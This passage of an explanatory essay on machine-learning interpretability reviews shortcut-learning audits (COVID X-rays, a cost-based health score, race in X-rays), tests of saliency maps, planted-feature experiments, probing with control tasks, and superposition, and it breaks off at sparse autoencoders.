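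Clever Hans, the horse in the title of Lapuschkin and colleagues' paper, seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that he was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see their faces. His examiners discovered this by removing the cue, the same method Lapuschkin and colleagues used on the classifier.

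The neural network had not learned to use the tag, probably in part because it had first trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images. It had, however, learned to treat plain blue padding around a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border, and on photographs of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The team had inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object by eye without noticing the problem. They found it only with a program that groups similar maps, which made the unusual group stand out. When they padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed considerably.

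So the inspection by eye missed at least one fault. Nobody has a list of the shortcuts these models learned, so nobody can calculate what proportion either method finds. Researchers who want that figure have to plant the shortcuts themselves. The sorting program also works from the maps, so it can't detect a feature that leaves no trace in them.

Whether an audit reveals a model's strategy depends on the method. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. During training, the network learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball could score from behind it. Relevance propagation assigned increasing importance to the tunnel area as the network learned this, but gradient-based maps showed nothing there. Gradient maps alone would not have revealed the strategy to an auditor,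 although anyone watching the game could see it.

### X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own networks in the same way and audited them. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built one representative model and varied it to produce hundreds of models to examine. Their results therefore apply directly to a training method that many groups had used, and only indirectly to the published systems.

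The positive images, 408 X-rays of 262 patients, came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore have got every answer right by recognising which collection an image came from, without detecting any disease.

The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because the positive and negative images came from the same region. These networks also did well on images from familiar sources and badly on the other dataset, as did simpler models. Results didn't improve when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had judged that their X-rays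 showed signs of the disease, so mismatched labels probably weren't the cause.

To find out what the networks were using, the team made attribution maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images instead of one baseline. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters marking the patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each collection.

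For more leads, the researchers trained another network to alter a negative X-ray until it resembled a positive one, and vice versa. This network changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the letters and borders too. These changes show which differences a network could exploit.

The strongest evidence again came from editing. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on a positive image with those on a negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised them more for the negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive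 images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These edits show that the networks relied on the letters and on the patient's position, but each figure is for one image, so they don't measure how much the networks did so on average.

Testing in other hospitals would not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, almost as well in new hospitals as in the training hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on sex will keep some of its apparent accuracy in the new hospitals. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This is a reasonable inference, since half of the performance disappeared outside the training hospitals and some of the rest probably depended on cues like these, but they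 did not measure how much.

The edited images also don't show how the networks encoded these cues. The letters, the borders and the height of the shoulders all indicate which collection an image came from. One network might combine them into a single hidden quantity, much as the rival bank's C combined income with length of residence, while another kept them separate. Exchanging the letters could still shift the output of both networks equally. An engineer repairing the first network might be able to correct for all three cues by altering one quantity, but in the second she would have to find each of them.

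Later work has concentrated on the image collections. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had put together. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positive images from one of those three, BIMCV. The two findings don't conflict, because their negative images came from another collection and the 2023 detectors checked only for particular kinds of shortcut.

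*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still cites shortcut learning as a major reason that a review one year into the pandemic found so few COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. It presents software that checks a collection of radiographs before anyone trains a model on it. This is sensible, but the software can catch only the kinds of problem its designers anticipated.

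*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, is less cautious. It credits COVID-19 imaging models with "excellent interpretability" because their attention maps highlight the diseased areas. DeGrave and colleagues' maps also highlighted the lungs in some images, although their networks relied heavily on shortcuts. A map that highlights the right area therefore can't replace an experiment like swapping the letters.

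### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems use commercial software to decide which patients with complex illnesses should receive extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used program that affected millions of people. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

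The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health systems used this prediction to measure how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore understated their needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues needed only the scores and separate information about the patients' health to find this, and it is doubtful that explanations of individual scores would have helped. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes, but one received care worth 9,000 dollars last year and the other, who struggled to get appointments, received 5,000 dollars' worth. A good cost model might give the second woman a lower score. An attribution would correctly identify her lower spending as the reason, and a counterfactual explanation would correctly show that higher bills would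 have raised her score. Somebody who believed that the score measured illness would see nothing wrong with either explanation.

Examining the hidden layers of such a model might not help either. If it were a neural network, a researcher might find an excellent representation of expected cost, which the developers had trained it to predict. The pneumonia models had a similar problem, because they predicted who would die after receiving the usual care, while the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. In both cases the developers chose the wrong thing to predict, and people noticed because they knew something about the patients that the model's output did not contain.

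### Race in X-ray images

Auditors can sometimes establish that a network detects something without being able to identify the features it uses. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 and did almost as well on images from hospitals outside their training data. *Reading Race* states that human experts can't do this, although none of the experiments it lists tested radiologists on the task.

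The researchers searched for the feature the networks relied on. Body mass index alone predicted race hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55, and a patient's diagnoses gave an AUC of at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the images, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.94 or more. The researchers also divided the X-rays into nine squares. Removing any one square made no real difference, and for most squares a network that saw only that square still did well. Even after the team filtered out the larger shapes until its radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, networks could still predict race from it.

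In most of these experiments, the researchers trained new networks on the altered images. The results therefore show that information about race is spread throughout an X-ray, in both coarse shapes and fine texture, but they do not show which parts of that information the original networks used. In a more direct test, the researchers covered the areas that the attribution maps highlighted and gave the masked images to a network trained on whole images. Its AUC fell only slightly and stayed above 0.86. Five radiologists also studied the maps, and the researchers found no region that consistently explained the predictions.

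An attribution map shows where in an image the important pixels are. That was enough to find the copyright tag, a visible object in one corner that could be cut out and pasted into other images. For race, there was no comparable object to move. When the race study appeared in a medical journal in 2022, Emory University's *Reading race* described the researchers' inability to explain how the machines identify race as the bigger issue.

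A network that diagnoses disease might pick up this information without anyone intending it to. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues replaced the last layer of a network they had trained to detect disease, and trained the new layer to predict race from the hidden activations. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The diagnosis may still not depend on this information, just as the imaginary bank's score did not depend on the number of children. The experiment is therefore not enough to support their conclusion that diagnostic models are likely to use such cues in their decisions. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to intervene on the hidden activations, as some have since done with language models that assess job applicants.

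*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, the published version of Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues' study, cites earlier work on models that would wrongly declare more Black and female patients healthy than white and male ones if hospitals used them. A hospital can measure such a gap by comparing its model's errors between groups, without interpreting the network. But it would still not know whether the network's information about race had caused the gap, and so whether removing that information would close it.

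## Controlled tests of input explanations, on models and on people

Auditors of working models can't tell how many shortcuts an explanation method has missed, so other researchers test the methods on models when they already know what the predictions are based on. They can destroy what a network has learned and check that the explanations change, or plant a feature that the network has to use and check that the explanations point to it.

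Without such a test, people tend to judge an attribution map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. *AttributionLab* calls this confirmation bias. If the map highlights a horse, the viewer concludes that the network uses the horse and that the method works, but both conclusions may be wrong.

### Destroying what the network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from a simple requirement. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a map that explains the network should change when somebody replaces the weights with random numbers. ("Saliency map" is another name for an attribution map.)

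"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took Inception v3, an image classifier, and made saliency maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. It then randomised the weights nearest the output, made the maps again, randomised the next block of layers, and so on, until after 17 steps nothing the network had learned was left. It did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and in a separate experiment randomised one layer at a time.

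They compared the maps before and after using three measures. Rank correlation orders the pixels by their scores in each map and measures how well the two orders agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. They calculated it both with and without the scores' signs, which distinguish pixels that count for a category from pixels that count against it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and the third measure compares the directions of the edges.

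The plain gradient changed, as it should, and so did GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the picture. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps look crisp. Its maps did not change, and still outlined the bird even when every weight was random and the network could no longer recognise one.

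Integrated gradients fell in between. The bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but when they were kept it dropped to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. Much of this follows from the formula, which multiplies an average slope by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. Pixels that match the baseline therefore always get zero, and the shape of the picture shows through whatever the slopes are.

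In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, because the labels were unrelated to the images. Gradient and GradCAM maps again changed a good deal. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape.

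Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions without a trained model. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. A radiologist who saw a crisp outline of a lung could easily take it as evidence that the network had examined the lung.

### Whether the test is fair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the images used. Each image in the standard digit collection contains one digit on an empty background. A random network responds to the digit because there is nothing else in the image, while the trained network does use the digit, so the two networks' maps may be similar and both be right.

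They designed tasks on which the two networks should differ. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map marked the espresso, while a random network's map marked both. Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, but that is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model. The plain gradient also passed, so the tests give no reason to prefer either method.

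Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the measurement. For a patch of two maps, SSIM is

(2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + k) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + k)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average scores in the patch before and after randomisation, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and c and k are constants. The covariance σ₁₂ measures how much the two maps vary together. If a method outputs fresh random noise each time, regardless of the network, the covariance averages zero, so the second fraction is close to zero when k is small compared with the variances. The test then registers a large change, and the method passes with an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success on this test.

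Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves some of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When they randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 categories remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay much the same, so it would do badly on a test that counts change as success. This argument is a weaker defence of a map that stays much the same even when every layer is randomised, as guided backpropagation's did.

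In their own comparison, Binder and his co-authors replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation located the important patches better than the gradient or integrated gradients did, which is roughly the reverse of the randomisation ranking. Binder and four of his co-authors had helped to develop relevance propagation, so they were not neutral, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on their neutrality. The group would keep the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check that a map depends on the weights, but stop using it to rank methods. They also suggest measuring change only in features to which the model responds, and excluding whatever passes through the skip connections. Both refinements have to be adapted to the individual network, so the test would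 lose the advantage of working on any network unchanged.

Researchers still use the original test, and have extended its use of a randomised network to probes and sparse autoencoders. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to the maps of a new image classifier and reports two correlations, one showing more similarity than the other. It concludes from the low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because a map of pure noise would also have had low similarity.

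### Pictures made to excite one unit

An attribution map applies to only one picture. To show what a hidden unit responds to in general, researchers start with random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to make the unit's activation as high as possible. The resulting images, called feature visualisations, are often strange but suggestive, full of repeated eyes or feathers. Because this method describes the inside of the network, it comes closer than attribution to showing what the network has learned to represent.

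Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network processes these synthetic pictures the way it processes photographs. They used the final units of an older version of Inception because each stands for a known category. If the synthetic picture for the cat unit captures what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. They measured the similarity of the activations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories.

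Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that the network's response to the synthetic cat resembled its response to photographs of cats no more than its responses to pictures of aeroplanes or pizzas did. The similarity rose only in the last third. So the synthetic picture shows something that can activate the cat unit, but the network probably recognises real cats by a different route. The experiment covers the last layer of one network. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but they did not expect it to differ in the middle layers too, where earlier researchers had reported units for parts of objects.

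They also prove a limit on what anyone can conclude from such pictures. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1, and a researcher has the picture that produces 1 and the picture that produces 0. If she predicts 0.5 for every other picture, she will never be wrong by more than 0.5. Without knowing more about the network, she can't use the two pictures to guarantee a better prediction, or even to determine whether a new picture's activation will be closer to 1 or to 0. As with the two lenders' networks, the reason is that many functions share the same highest and lowest points and differ everywhere else. She could guarantee a better prediction if she knew, for instance, that the activation changes only slowly from one picture to the next.

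Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using these pictures to form hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by other means. People who control a model can also deliberately make its explanations misleading, so an auditor should not rely on explanations alone.

### Planting a feature the network has to use

A method can pass every check so far and still highlight the wrong thing, because none of them establishes what the correct map would be. Planting a feature in the images doesn't always solve this, because the network may not use it. If someone stamps a watermark on every photograph of one bird species, the network may still identify the species from the bird, in which case a map that highlights the bird is correct.

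Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by taking photographs of two similar bird species and reassigning the labels by coin toss, so that the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label. Then they altered part of each picture that now had the first label, by adding a watermark or blur, or by changing the brightness, hue or pixel noise. A network that used only the birds' appearance would be right half the time, so any network that reached 95% accuracy had to be using the alteration.

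Seventy of the 100 networks trained this way passed that mark. For these, nearly all of the attribution should fall within the altered area. If that area covered 40% of the picture, a map of random scores would put 40% of its attribution there. SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69% for an area of that size, but nearly a third of its attribution still went to parts of the picture that could not have predicted the label.

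That figure may be a little unfair to the methods. A network may have to compare an area with its surroundings to detect that it is unusually bright. It would then be using the surroundings to correct another input, as the lender's model used recent wages. Detecting a watermark hardly requires such a comparison, and SHAP did respond more reliably to watermarks than to other alterations. But the methods often failed to mark the place where a watermark was missing, although its absence was just as good a reason for choosing the other label.

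Zhou and colleagues also kept a proportion r of the original labels. With r = 0.8, a model that uses only the bird can reach at most 80% accuracy, while one that uses the alteration can reach 100%. The Shapley formula averages the gain from adding the alteration first and from adding it last. Adding it first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it last raises it from at most 80% to 100%, so the average gain is at least 35 of the 50 points. The alteration should therefore receive at least 70% of the credit, or at least 1.5 − r in general. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but it followed this pattern only for watermarks.

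In an experiment with text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. Like many language networks, it had an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight before combining them, and some researchers had treated these weights as explanations. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. This shows that a network can depend entirely on words that receive little more attention than others, but the network was small and had a single attention step, so the figure shouldn't be applied to current language models.

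Planted features also expose a weakness in tests like Binder's, which remove the highest-scoring features and check how the output changes. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that responds if either of two features is present, like the lender's model with its two flags. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so the test would wrongly count that feature as irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues recommend instead that before a hospital trusts a method on its real model, its engineers train another model that has to use a known feature and check that the method finds it.

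### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

The rehearsal assumes that the engineers know what to plant. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the more realistic case in which they don't. The team trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to all images of children who had not reached puberty. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background in place of the tag.

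They confirmed each shortcut by adding it to images that the network had assigned to another category. A faulty network switched to the planted category more than 85% of the time, and a sound one less than 10%. They then used SSIM to measure how closely each network's maps for tagged images matched an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Attribution method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
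|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but also when it did not. On the dog photographs, the gradient's maps matched the ideal slightly better for the network that did not rely on the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore have concluded little from it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had already found some methods prone to such false positives, using networks for which the relative importance of the features was known.

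If the engineer doesn't suspect the tag, she may look only at images without it, where no map can highlight it. The faulty network's maps might still look odd in some other way. For the first three methods in the table, the similarity between maps from faulty and sound networks was 0.32 to 0.42 on such images, which is fairly weak by the team's rule of thumb. But maps from two sound networks with different random starts may also differ, and an engineer usually has only one network. All the methods failed on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

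They also tried TCAV, which tests whether a prediction depends on a user-supplied concept and works on hidden activations instead of pixels. It detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but only when the user had named them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a score for comparing all types of method on that task.

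### Whether people notice a faulty model

A map that scores badly against an ideal might still help an attentive person reach the right conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or no explanation, and some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

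| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV results decided against the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning. But unwarned people with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4, whereas people without explanations gave both a 4. These two explanations seem to have made people hesitate, though a 3 would be unlikely to stop a hospital from installing the model. The influential training images lowered confidence in the sound model as much as in the faulty one, so they caused general doubt and did not help people tell the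 models apart.

The participants in this experiment were judging a model, and most had some experience with machine learning. A person who has been refused a loan or lost a case has less experience and usually sees only one decision. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by other researchers in which attribution maps helped people with image tasks no more than similar pictures from the training data did.

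### Trust in an unfavourable court ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to the UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

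On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people's sense that the court respected them.

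These are large differences for a few lines of text, although people may behave differently when they actually lose a case than when they imagine losing one. The study measures persuasion and could hardly have measured faithfulness, because participants responded to an imagined ruling and would have answered the same way whether or not the explanation matched any real system's computation. If respect accounts for most of the effect, a courteous explanation that misdescribed the system might raise trust just as much.

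The researchers see the result as good news for courts, which it is when the rulings are right, but an explanation that discourages someone from appealing a wrong ruling harms that person. The Court of Justice wanted CK to have an explanation that would enable her to challenge her credit assessment, and a lower intention to appeal is not evidence that an explanation does this. A better experiment would include some wrong rulings and false explanations, and count how many people with good grounds for an appeal still wanted to bring one.

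## Decoding studies, which read properties out of hidden layers

An attribution map scores the pixels or words that go into a network but doesn't show what happens in its hidden layers. Researchers with access to the network can record its hidden activations and try to read a property from them, such as the district where an applicant lives. Barez and colleagues report that decoding studies were common between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued a great deal of information in network activations. Much of this turned out to be weak evidence about what the networks had learned, because hidden layers can contain information even before training, and a network may not use the information they contain.

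### How a probe works

The imaginary bank's larger network has 200 hidden units and receives a year of transactions but no postcode. To find out whether the hidden layer reveals who lives in Riverside, a researcher leaves the network's weights alone, runs applicants with known addresses through it, and records 200 activations for each. She then trains a linear probe:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of 200 weights, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and the rest of the formula turns it into a probability p that the applicant lives in Riverside. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

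−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 for people from Riverside and 0 for everyone else. The sum runs over the applicants, and a confident mistake adds far more to it than a hesitant one. The researcher then scores the probe on applicants she kept out of the training.

The score would mean nothing if the probe were not tested on new sentences. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model, has 768 activations per layer. If the researcher has 300 sentences, each labelled positive or negative, fitting the probe to them amounts to solving 300 equations with 769 unknowns, which is nearly always possible whatever the labels are. Even if she had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, the probe could be right about every training sentence, but it would be right about only half the time on new ones.

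On a test set of only 300 new sentences, guessing scores 55% or more about one time in twenty. If a researcher tries all twelve layers of BERT and reports only the best score, that score may well be due to luck.

### Control tasks

Even a good score on a large test set can mislead, because new sentences contain familiar words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by memorising them. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, another language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave every distinct word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might be number 17 in every sentence. These tags follow no grammar, and a probe can learn them only word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

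selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes read parts of speech equally well. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe that memorises.

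The method assumes that the representation does not contain the random tags, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. The paper's own probe, which prompts the language model, got 74.5% of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, so a hidden layer that records the word has in a sense recorded the tag too. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the layer as well as the probe.

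Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

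### Information the task never needed

Selectivity concerns the probe, not whether the network needed the property for its own task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) investigated that question in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by making verb tense useless for the task. They trained networks to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For some networks, they used only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the answer. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

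Probes then read the tense of new sentences from both networks. In one typical design, they were right 82.8% of the time for the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results. Memorised words can't explain the tense results, because the words that showed the tense in the test sentences did not occur in the probe's training sentences.

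Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. These are lists of numbers, one per word, that another program had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors in the same design, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Networks also encoded a property well above chance in an artificial task where it occurred at random, independently of the right answers.

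The X-ray network from which researchers read patients' race may likewise have simply passed on what was in the image.

### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and some appeared statistically significant by chance.

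*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a copy of BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual 5% threshold, as in the salmon, though they would probably not pass after correction for the number of comparisons. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success on sentences outside its training set, which is harder to attribute to chance.

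A probe can detect sentiment in the hidden layers of a random network because the network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so the average for a sentence depends on whether it contains "awful" or "wonderful". The probe learns to link these averages to sentiment using information already in the text, although the network itself has learned nothing.

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with random copies of itself. The researcher scores her probe on the trained network, then replaces the weights with random ones B times, trains a new probe each time, and calculates

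p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 out of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Adebayo and colleagues' test of saliency maps also compares a trained network with random ones, but the comparison here yields a probability instead of a visual impression.

Even familiar findings have trouble passing this test. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The team also ran place names through Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and probed for latitude and longitude. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to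 about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the network.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Word counts alone predict the sentiment of film reviews fairly well, so a trained network has little room to do better, and 1,000 sentences may be too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers suggest adding a property that a linear probe can't read from the words alone. For the Riverside probe, copies of the bank's network with random weights would show how much about the district can be inferred from the transactions. If the probe did better on the trained network, training would have made the district easier to read, though the bank's score might still not depend on the district.

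### Concept vectors

The weights of a probe also define a direction in the hidden layer, and researchers can examine how the output changes along it. TCAV, which detected the planted hospital tag when users named it, works this way. The user supplies examples with and without a concept, such as striped and unstriped pictures. As Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe it, the first step is an ordinary linear probe that separates the two sets. Its weights w are the concept vector. The method then calculates

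S = ∇g(h) · w

where g is the part of the network after the hidden layer and ∇g(h) lists the slopes of its output with respect to each activation. S is positive if a slight move towards "striped" raises the score for, say, zebra. TCAV reports the share of zebra pictures for which this is the case.

S depends on the later layers, so it is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses the concept. But like any gradient, it describes only the effect of very small changes. The concept vector, like the Riverside direction, may also represent something other than the concept it is named after, such as low rent.

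### More features than hidden units

A single hidden unit can respond to several unrelated things, so the simpler method of checking what each unit responds to often fails. One proposed explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

Suppose a layer with two units has to record three features of an applicant: whether they live in Riverside, whether they have just changed jobs, and whether they have an overdraft. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but training could space three directions equally around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activation is the sum of the directions for the features that apply to the applicant. A decoder reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing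 a negative total with zero.

| True of the applicant | Hidden activation | Readings for Riverside, new job, overdraft |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Riverside and new job | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature applies. When two apply, each reading drops to a half, and when all three apply, they cancel out. Researchers call this interference. Packing features this way works well only if they rarely occur together, which is true of many things a text might mention.

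In this layer, the first unit rises for Riverside and falls for the other two features, so no single label fits it. Shi and colleagues point out, however, that units can respond to several features without superposition. If the feature directions are at right angles but don't line up with the units, every unit mixes several features even though the layer has enough dimensions for all of them.

How many features fit in a layer depends on how the next layer, or the researcher, reads them. According to Shi and colleagues, if one linear formula has to read every combination, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features present at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination can work with a width roughly proportional to that number.

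### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing when nobody knows the directions in advance. It rewrites each hidden activation h as a list of feature values z, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

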